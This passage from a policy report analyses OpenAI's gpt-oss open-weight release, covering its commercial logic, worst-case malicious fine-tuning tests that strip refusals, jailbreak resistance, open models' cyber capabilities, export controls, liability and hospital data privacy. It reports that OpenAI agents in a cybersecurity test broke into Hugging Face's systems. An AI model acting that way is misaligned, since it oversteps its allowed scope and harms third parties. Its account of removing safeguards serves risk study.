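If *a* = 10, *m* = $100, *b* = 90, *q* = 0.2 and *n* = $80, the company loses $1,000 from the 10 customers who stop paying. Of the other 90 adopters, 18 later buy something, which brings in $1,440. The release is profitable if *K* is less than $440 for every 100 adopters.

**Illustration with invented figures, per 100 adopters**

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *q* | Gain | Lost margin | Result before *K* |
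|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good rival open models exist | 10 | 90 | 0.20 | $1,440 | $1,000 | +$440 |
| No good rival open model exists | 60 | 40 | 0.20 | $640 | $6,000 | −$5,360 |
| Rivals exist, but most later buyers would have bought anyway | 10 | 90 | 0.05 | $360 | $1,000 | −$640 |

Without a good rival open model, many of the 90 would have had to pay for a closed one. The second row shows the case where 50 would have paid and 40 would have gone without. The release then loses a great deal of money. At these margins, a release stops being profitable once 14 of every 100 adopters would otherwise have been paying customers, even if the model costs nothing to make.

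This would explain why OpenAI became interested in open weights only after others had published good ones, and why it kept its best models closed. In August 2025 no open model matched GPT-5, so if OpenAI had published its weights, many of the people who downloaded them would have been customers it was losing. Meta had much less to lose, since it had only recently begun selling access to models and presumably had few API customers. That may be partly why it could publish a version of Muse Spark, its main model, in October 2026. By then every developer also had somewhat less reason to keep its flagship closed, because Kimi K3 had come close to the best closed models.

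The last row shows how easily a company could overestimate the benefit. Only purchases that the release causes should count towards *q*. If a developer would have bought a ChatGPT subscription even while using DeepSeek's weights, OpenAI gains nothing by getting that developer to use gpt-oss instead.

### Whether users of open models become customers

The result depends heavily on *q*, and neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published a figure for it. OpenAI told journalists that most of its API customers also used open models, but those customers may well have started with the paid API and added open models later to save money.

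The closest public evidence comes from Moonshot, which unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights within ten days. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. So many people will pay a developer for access to a model even when its weights are about to be published.

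We can't infer much about OpenAI from that. K3's weights weren't out yet, and at 2.8 trillion parameters the model is far too large for most users to run themselves, so subscribers had no free alternative, but many people can run gpt-oss-20b on a laptop. Moonshot was also selling the same model it planned to publish, whereas OpenAI needs gpt-oss users to move to a different, closed model.

### What gpt-oss cost to make

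OpenAI reports that the final training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and that gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* estimates that, at cloud rental prices of $2 to $4 an hour, the larger model would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million and the smaller one between $420,000 and $840,000. Altman, by contrast, called the release "the result of billions of dollars of research".

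Xu thinks the figure for computing time is misleading because it leaves out all the work before the final run. He made the same complaint about DeepSeek's figure for R1. He's right if the question is what it takes to become able to build such a model. But OpenAI had already paid for much of that research to build its commercial models, and it would have spent the money whether or not it released gpt-oss. According to the launch post, OpenAI used techniques from o3 and other internal models to train gpt-oss.

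Only the extra costs of releasing the models matter to the decision to release them. These include the final training runs, safety tests, staff time and a $500,000 competition for outsiders to find flaws in the models. The rental estimate is therefore a rough minimum for *K*, and Altman's figure, in the billions, is far too high. In the first row of the illustration, each adopter contributes $4.40 toward *K*, so OpenAI would need between about 1 million and 2.1 million adopters to pay for the computing alone.

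A few million dollars is a small sum for OpenAI. This makes the commercial explanation more plausible, since the company could afford to risk it without knowing *q*. But it also means OpenAI could have released the models for goodwill, or to please the government, without expecting to make the money back.

Mowshowitz thinks releasing gpt-oss hurts OpenAI mainly by helping its competitors. They can train their own models on gpt-oss's reasoning and use it to work out how OpenAI trains its models, which would shorten OpenAI's lead and reduce what it can charge for its best products. He concedes that the damage would be small if gpt-oss weren't good enough for anyone to want to use it.

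### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI withheld the training data, most details of its training methods and its flagship models. Turing Post noted that it also withheld the base models. A base model is the result of the first stage of training, before the developer teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers value base models because they are easier to study and adapt.

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued before the launch that OpenAI had used only publicly known components in gpt-oss so that it could release a useful model without exposing the designs behind its paid ones. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that companies in this position try to "minimize the IP leak and remove any risk to their core business" while still giving developers something useful. Goldman's article also says that OpenAI kept the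 model's routing mechanism secret, but the model card describes it. A developer can't really hide the architecture of an open-weight model, because nobody could run the weights without it. The only way to protect a new design is to leave it out, as Patel thought OpenAI had done.

UNU's post goes further and suggests that OpenAI deliberately limited the gpt-oss models to protect its premium products. It cites the models' higher rate of invented facts and weaker resistance to manipulation. The evidence for this is thin. Small models store fewer facts than large ones, so gpt-oss would probably have invented more facts whatever OpenAI intended.

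What OpenAI held back shows that it was protecting its business, but not that it released the model for business reasons. A company that published a model out of public spirit would still want to keep its trade secrets. Some of the secrecy also has a safety justification, since a base model hasn't yet learned to refuse anything.

### Two days before GPT-5

The release of GPT-5 on 7 August fits Lambert's account. OpenAI gave away a model roughly as good as o4-mini just before it started selling a better one.

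The timing was partly an accident, though. If OpenAI hadn't postponed the open model twice, the two launches would have been weeks apart. If OpenAI wanted publicity for gpt-oss, launching it so close to GPT-5 was a poor choice. Manik Surtani, head of open source at the payments company Block, complained in *GPT-5 is getting all the buzz* (2025) that GPT-5 was drawing attention away from the open models, which he thought mattered more.

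### The Jalapeño benchmark

A year later OpenAI found another commercial use for gpt-oss-120b. In August 2026 it published the first measurements of Jalapeño, a chip it had designed for running models. It tested the chip with gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis. With gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI reported a peak of 85,448 tokens per second per kilowatt of the chip's rated power, against 44,960 for Nvidia's GB200. The time for a complete response fell from 1.80 seconds to 1.03. SemiAnalysis watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory but got all its figures from the company and didn't run the full set of tests.

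An open-weight model is useful here because other chipmakers can run it on their own hardware and compare the results. OpenAI says Jalapeño had an even larger advantage on its closed frontier models, but outsiders can't check this claim. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, used the gpt-oss-120b result to argue that the company gains by developing its own chips, models and products together.

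OpenAI probably didn't release gpt-oss with this in mind. The company says the three open-weight models weren't part of the chip's original production plan and that its staff got them running well within two months, using its own coding tools. It could also have made a public comparison with the DeepSeek and Moonshot models alone.

### The missing successor

Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), which covered those results, still described the OpenAI model in the test as the company's latest open-source model. OpenAI appears to have released no general successor since.

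This counts against two of the commercial mechanisms, keeping developers on OpenAI's formats and holding down rivals' prices. Both would require OpenAI to update the open model regularly, because few people adopt an ageing model when better ones are free. Meta, by contrast, published two open-weight models within ten weeks. OpenAI's record fits better with aims that a single release could achieve, such as repairing its reputation after DeepSeek or clearing the way for GPT-5. A single release would also fit Altman's statement in January 2025 that a new open-source strategy wasn't the company's highest priority at the time.

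The illustration makes it harder to explain on commercial grounds why OpenAI hasn't released a successor to gpt-oss. Rival open models have improved greatly since 2025, so more of the people who would adopt a new one from OpenAI already use someone else's. OpenAI would therefore lose fewer paying customers by releasing a successor than it did by releasing gpt-oss. If it released gpt-oss mainly for profit, there is probably no successor because too few gpt-oss users went on to buy anything, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to check this.

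## The case against release and the safety evidence

Safety may be another reason OpenAI hasn't published a successor to gpt-oss. The gpt-oss models passed the company's malicious fine-tuning tests in 2025, but a model strong enough to compete with the open-weight models of late 2026 might not, because much of what makes a model useful to programmers also makes it useful to attackers.

### What a developer gives up

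A company that keeps its weights closed can train the model to refuse harmful requests and use other programs to check its inputs and outputs. It can also watch for misuse, ban customers who persist, fix weaknesses as people discover them, and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, only the refusal training remains, and anyone with the weights can remove it with further training. The developer cannot see or recall copies running on private machines.

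A developer can correct a mistake about a model only if the model is closed. Before publishing weights, it also has to predict what people will be able to do with them later. People keep finding better ways to fine-tune models and connect them to other software, and they can apply those methods to weights published years earlier.

Anthropic, the most prominent company on this side of the argument, has never published the weights of its Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out its position in a July 2026 post on the company's website. He argues that open weights can carry more risk for these same reasons, though he doesn't say outright why Claude stays closed.

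In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because the model could build complete exploits (working attacks on flaws in software) without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to give these defenders a head start before attackers got similar models. The defenders found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. An open-weight release can't provide this head start because it reaches defenders and attackers on the same day.

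Amodei doesn't want to ban open-weight models. He calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and would require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. But Anthropic didn't sign the July open letter defending open weights (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026), and Amodei rejects the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if all went well.

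Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because closed-model companies stand to gain when governments scrutinize open models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. That warning appears in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), which put OpenAI on Anthropic's side two days before the date of the open letter that OpenAI signed. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to prefer evidence from people who don't sell models, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can recall a published file.

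Keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says it then paused some training for two weeks, isolated its training systems more strictly and added safeguards to its next model. It could do this because it still controlled its models.

### OpenAI's two release tests

OpenAI decides what it may release under its Preparedness Framework, which tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High, the level below Critical, if it could significantly amplify existing ways of causing severe harm. In biology, this means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In self-improvement, it means helping every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would as their assistant.

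OpenAI can release a closed model that reaches High if it thinks the safeguards reduce the risk enough. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a closed product that it treated as High in biology. Users can remove most of the safeguards from an open model, so reaching High in effect rules out an open release.

OpenAI set two tests for gpt-oss in the model card. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the fixed High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. This second test concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. OpenAI concluded that the model passed both tests.

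The released version of gpt-oss-120b did well in ordinary safety tests. Against known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), it gave acceptable answers 98% to 99% of the time, about as often as o4-mini. But an attacker who has the weights can alter the model and use that version instead.

### The worst-case study

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work behind OpenAI's answers. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and millions of dollars for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss-120b but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker and made one altered version of the model for biology and another for cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from the High threshold in that area and some extra training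 was unlikely to change that.

Removing the refusals was easy. The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities, which confirms the main technical premise of the case against release. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the original training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology data, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount.

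The biology tests compared the models with human specialists, most of them scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience.

| Test | Human score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on creating biological threats | about 20% | The released model refused and scored zero; the altered one beat the experts |
| Tacit knowledge, which people usually learn only by doing the work | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Every model scored between the two |
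| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | Every model scored higher |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in published lab procedures | 42% for the median expert | Every model scored lower |
| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Every model scored lower |

The models were strong on written knowledge and weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. That weakness was an important part of OpenAI's case that gpt-oss stayed below the High capability threshold.

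On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on everything else. In the model card, which used the final version of gpt-oss, o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge too, by 1.2 points according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Differences this small could easily be chance. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On these, the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access.

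The altered model generally outperformed the open-weight models R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but mostly by small margins. Its lead was clearest on TroubleshootingBench, where even the unaltered gpt-oss beat those three models by more than chance would explain. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to open models' abilities in biology without advancing them much.

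The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity. OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level challenges, the altered model's improvement was within the margin of error, and it scored three points below o3, according to the model card. OpenAI also built five simulated networks to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack, and no model succeeded without help.

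Most of these failures happened because the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking itself. This was reassuring in August 2025, but it also meant that ordinary progress in training models for long tasks would make them better attackers.

### What the study left open

The comparison with o3 measures what the models can do but not how easily an attacker can use them. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the model or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. An attacker who uses the real o3 has to get past the safeguards every time and may lose the account, but faces neither problem with gpt-oss. An open model can therefore be more useful than o3 to someone who wants to cause harm, even if it is weaker.

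By contrast, the comparison with other open models probably overstates the small danger that gpt-oss added. OpenAI retrained only its own model, so it compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with competitors in their ordinary state. This strengthens the case for the release, but it also suggests that open models in general were already more dangerous than their scores indicated.

Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they had fairly little training data, used simple tools, and didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also note that most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and that some had margins of error of several points.

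OpenAI was also judging its own product. It showed an early draft of the study and some unpublished details to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They had an hour to question the people who had designed the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as highly urgent. As a result, it trained the altered model on more examples of faulty lab procedures, added TroubleshootingBench, whose questions aren't available online, updated the virology test and separated refusals from genuine failures in its results.

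OpenAI turned down the other three urgent requests and explained why:

- The reviewers wanted every test to let the model try several times and keep the best attempt. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little gain from the rest.
- They wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that dropping it would leave a large gap. This probably didn't decide the outcome, since the models also fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench.
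- They wanted to know how far an open model could supply the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, so the exercise would reveal little.

OpenAI's last answer is fair but incomplete. If closed models rarely refuse the questions, the questions can't measure the main advantage an open model gives an attacker, which is that it can't be made to refuse.

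### A baseline that can rise step by step

OpenAI's second test follows an approach that academics had developed for judging open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step version from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor specifies the threat, identifies the risks and defences that exist without open models, gathers evidence of what risk publication would add, considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. This makes sense for a single release, because keeping one model private prevents very little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

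Small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases. Suppose that experts score 60 on a test of dangerous knowledge, the best open model scores 40, and developers agree never to publish a model that beats the best open one by more than four points. The first new model can score 44, which allows the next to score 48. The fifth can match the experts without anyone breaking the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that developers also measure risk against a fixed level.

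The open models available for comparison improved while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. At first the company compared it mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally stronger on biology. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found that they could compete with the altered gpt-oss. OpenAI could then say more confidently that gpt-oss added little, although gpt-oss itself had not changed.

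Developers have two replies. One is to combine the marginal test with a fixed limit, as OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues recommend this because a series of releases could otherwise "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels". The other is that the baseline will rise whatever any single company does, since Kimi K2 and Qwen3 would have been available even if OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private. That defence is reasonable for a company whose model is no better than the rest, but much weaker for the company that publishes the best open model, because its release raises the baseline.

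*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes matching precautions to a model's distance from the closed frontier. A model that exceeded the frontier would need the most thorough tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while one well below it would need only a simplified evaluation. This concentrates effort on the least familiar models. But when the frontier moves quickly, a model well below it can still be more dangerous than any that existed a year earlier, so requiring only a simplified evaluation has the same flaw as the marginal test.

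### Open models and cyberattacks in 2026

Most of the newer evidence concerns cybersecurity, and much of it comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for most of 2025.

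The estimate rests mainly on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, it did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also ran a longer exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the longer exercise weaker evidence because it has only a few such exercises and the simulated network had no defenders. The safeguards on the open models barely hindered the testing. A full run of the longer exercise cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5.

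AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. Its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large advances that closed models made in April 2026, but two later releases give some indication.

The first was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which AISI tested with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which no model had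 done before Mythos Preview in April.

Z.ai released the second, GLM-5.3, in August. Fasano and colleagues found that, like Mythos Preview, it was good at building complete exploits without help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that the model could cheaply attack software whose users hadn't yet received a published fix. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on a broader index of cyber ability.

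### Astra and the two tests

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI released Astra two days later as a closed product with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts that sought forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors use and limits the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

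People who had Astra's weights could avoid all of these protections. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives an idea of what the model could do without them, because AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for its tests. In every run it completed, Astra broke into a simulated network that had stronger security and no attack route planted by its designers, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

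If open models stay four to seven months behind, one with Astra's abilities will appear between January and April 2027. OpenAI's two tests, one for marginal risk and one that sets a fixed limit, would then conflict for the first time. Both favoured releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. By the spring of 2027, publishing a model like Astra might add little to what other open models could do, but the model would still be at the Critical level, so a developer could publish it only by looking at marginal risk alone.

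The fixed limit probably already rules out much weaker models. OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. By June, GLM-5.2 had caught up with February's best closed models on AISI's short tasks. A new OpenAI model good enough to lead the open-weight field would therefore probably count as High and fail the first test. This explains the lack of a successor at least as well as poor commercial results would, though OpenAI doesn't appear to have given it as the reason. The company could publish a weaker model, but developers would have little reason to choose it.

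These thresholds bind only OpenAI. Meta published Muse Spark Open six weeks after OpenAI's announcement about Astra, under its own safety criteria.

Better safeguards could make the first test easier to pass. Wallace and colleagues hope for methods that stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks, and Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules. AISI believes that no current approach guarantees safety.

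### Export controls

Governments could restrict publication by treating weights as an export. Since people in any country can download published weights, requiring a licence would amount to banning publication. The United States has so far avoided this. An article in Just Security points out that the Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion, which the Trump administration dropped in 2025, covered only closed weights. It argues that controls on open models would be evaded, disrupt innovation and reduce American influence, and that it would be better to assess each model's risk and choose a suitable form of release.

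The first American export control on AI models applied to closed models. Lawfare reported that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible jailbreak of their cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download the model and run it on its own hardware.

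The order worked because Anthropic still controlled the models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can also reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The episode gave customers a reason to prefer open weights, because a government can't switch off a model they run themselves. After 12 June, a developer that wanted foreign customers would have had more reason to publish its weights.

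Chinese export limits could change the baseline for judging Western releases. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering limits on exports of Chinese AI, including open weights. If China stopped publishing strong models, Western developers could no longer argue that attackers would have such models anyway, and OpenAI's second test would become harder to pass. An American ban on using Chinese models wouldn't have this effect. As Amodei notes, people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and they could still download the weights. He prefers to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which would slow the training of strong models there, whether open or closed.

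### Liability

A liability safe harbour would protect developers that passed agreed tests before publishing a model from some or all lawsuits over what other people did with the weights. It would change developers' incentives without forbidding anything. The law is unclear about how far a developer is responsible when a stranger causes harm with an altered copy of its model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm from copies that others had cheaply fine-tuned. Many open-source developers opposed the bill.

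Liability adds a cost to the earlier calculation of when a release pays. A one-in-10,000 chance of paying $10 billion costs $1 million on average, a noticeable addition to the few million dollars it took to train gpt-oss. A safe harbour would remove much of that cost but add the cost of the tests. Large companies would benefit most, because a start-up couldn't pay $10 billion anyway and so has less to fear from such a judgment.

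The effect on safety would depend on the tests. If a developer only had to show that its model was little more dangerous than existing open models, the law would protect a series of releases that each added a little danger, however large the total became. If the model had to stay below a fixed limit even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss would have qualified on OpenAI's figures and Astra wouldn't. A developer could also decline the protection and publish a dangerous model at its own risk. The mandatory testing that Amodei proposes is meant to prevent that. He accepts that such testing would work only if China took part. He thinks China might do so, at least for biological weapons, because it has its own interest in preventing them.

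## Whether local deployment reduces data exposure

OpenAI and the AI Action Plan both recommended open-weight models for data that an organisation can't send to an outside vendor. Their advice assumes that running a model on the organisation's own machines keeps that data private, which is partly true.

Suppose a hospital in Germany wants a reasoning model to summarise a patient's record. The hospital already stores it in its own systems, and how it deploys the model affects who else can see the record.

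### One patient record, four arrangements

For the two API arrangements, the terms below are those in OpenAI's developer documentation.

| | Standard API | API with zero data retention | Third-party hosting of open weights | Local deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the record | OpenAI's systems, and staff who review possible misuse | OpenAI's systems while they process it; normally no staff | The host's systems, and staff with access to its servers | The hospital's administrators |
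| How long it is kept | Up to 30 days, or longer if law or security requires | Not after the answer, with exceptions | As long as the host's contract allows | As long as the hospital keeps its logs and backups |
| Whose courts can demand it | American and German | The same, but there is little stored to demand | Those of the host's country, and German | German |
| What one breach reveals | Recent requests from many customers | Requests in progress, and account details | Recent requests from many of the host's customers | This hospital's logs, and perhaps the systems connected to the model |

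Under the standard terms, OpenAI doesn't train on the record unless the hospital agrees, but it keeps the request and the answer for 30 days in logs that it uses to look for misuse. If the hospital's programmer uploads the record as a file or stores the exchange as a conversation, OpenAI keeps it until somebody deletes it. The programmer may do this for technical reasons, without anyone at the hospital considering the effect on privacy.

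Zero data retention removes most of this exposure, but OpenAI has to approve the customer first, and there are exceptions. The setting doesn't cover stored files, conversations or batch jobs, so these can leave data behind. To speed up repeated requests, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. It also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and a person reviews them. A children's hospital might worry about this, since the software could flag a clinical photograph by mistake.

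The vendor can also change the terms. OpenAI reserves the right to tell a customer in writing that a particular model no longer qualifies for zero retention. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it imposed 30-day retention on all traffic, overriding customers' existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Customers could keep their old terms only by staying on older models.

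A hospital that uses gpt-oss through a hosting company sends patient records to that company instead of to OpenAI. The model's open licence does not govern what the host does with the data. Many hosts promise not to keep requests, which puts the hospital in much the same position as with OpenAI's zero-retention option, except that it now depends on a company that may be smaller and less closely scrutinised. The hospital can, however, change hosts without changing models.

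Renting a private section of a cloud doesn't fully prevent data exposure. Chutes, a hosting company, points out that this setup gives companies more control over the network and where data is stored, but leaves the data exposed while the model is running. Chutes sells a remedy for that problem, but the technical point is sound, because an ordinary server has to decrypt a document before a model can read it. Many companies that call their deployment local run the model on rented machines, where someone at the cloud company could in principle read the memory.

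OpenAI lets customers choose among ten regions for storing their data, but it offers processing within the region in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. The German hospital could therefore have its record stored and processed in Europe, while a British hospital could have its record stored in Britain but processed elsewhere. Both records would remain under American jurisdiction, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee French data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. A European-owned host avoids most of this problem, and local deployment avoids it completely.

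Two incidents from 2025 show how much the effect of a breach depends on what the vendor has stored. In January the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories. In November OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The attacker got the names and email addresses of API customers but none of their requests, because Mixpanel never had them. Zero retention would have protected the patient record in a breach like DeepSeek's, but it wouldn't have protected the names and email addresses of the hospital's staff in one like Mixpanel's.

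### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can override a provider's data retention policy. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other news publishers wanted users' conversations as evidence. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She changed her mind on 13 May, partly because OpenAI wouldn't say whether it would set aside deleted chats voluntarily. She ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

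OpenAI (2025) wrote to the court the next day that the order would force it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to its customers. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang repeated that the data wouldn't become public and that the order wasn't permanent (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025). A month later the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. He thought it fair to infer that some people would want to delete their chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025).

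According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero retention, whose requests OpenAI had never stored. The company kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

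OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved in October. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers named.

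If the German hospital had been using the standard API that summer, OpenAI would have had to keep the patient's record well past the usual 30 days, and could have deleted it in the autumn. OpenAI would still have an American hospital's record. With zero retention, OpenAI would have had nothing to preserve, and with third-party hosting or local deployment, the order wouldn't have applied. Willison thought at the time that the order put OpenAI at a large competitive disadvantage, because paying API customers could move to vendors whose retention policies hadn't been overridden by a court.

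The same case also led to orders to hand over logs, not just preserve them. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size, then tried to narrow it to conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Stein upheld the order in January 2026, reasoning that users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations (National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026)). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

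These were ChatGPT logs, so this stage of the case posed less risk to a hospital using the API than to a doctor who had pasted a record into a personal ChatGPT account. Removing names protects medical text less than it protects most other text, because a rare diagnosis and a date can be enough to identify someone. National Law Review warns employers about this use of consumer tools, since the organisation may not know what its staff have submitted. A local model reduces this exposure only if it's good enough that staff stop using their personal accounts.

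If a patient sues the hospital, a German court can also order it to produce any logs it has kept from its local model. But the hospital would know about the demand and could contest it directly. The ChatGPT users weren't parties to the copyright case and had to rely on OpenAI to argue for them.

### What can go wrong on the hospital's own server

An organisation that runs a model in-house takes over security work that the vendor used to do. In a Mozilla survey, 26% of respondents named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle to using open models, which suggests that many organisations doubt they can do this work well.

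Some of the risk comes from the hospital's own staff. Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches attributed about 30% of healthcare breaches to insiders, including people who made mistakes. An administrator who can read the model server's logs may see records that the hospital's main system would have hidden from them. Reasoning models make this worse because they often repeat details of the record in their chain of thought. If the server saves that text for debugging, the hospital has an extra copy of the patient's history outside the system built to protect it.

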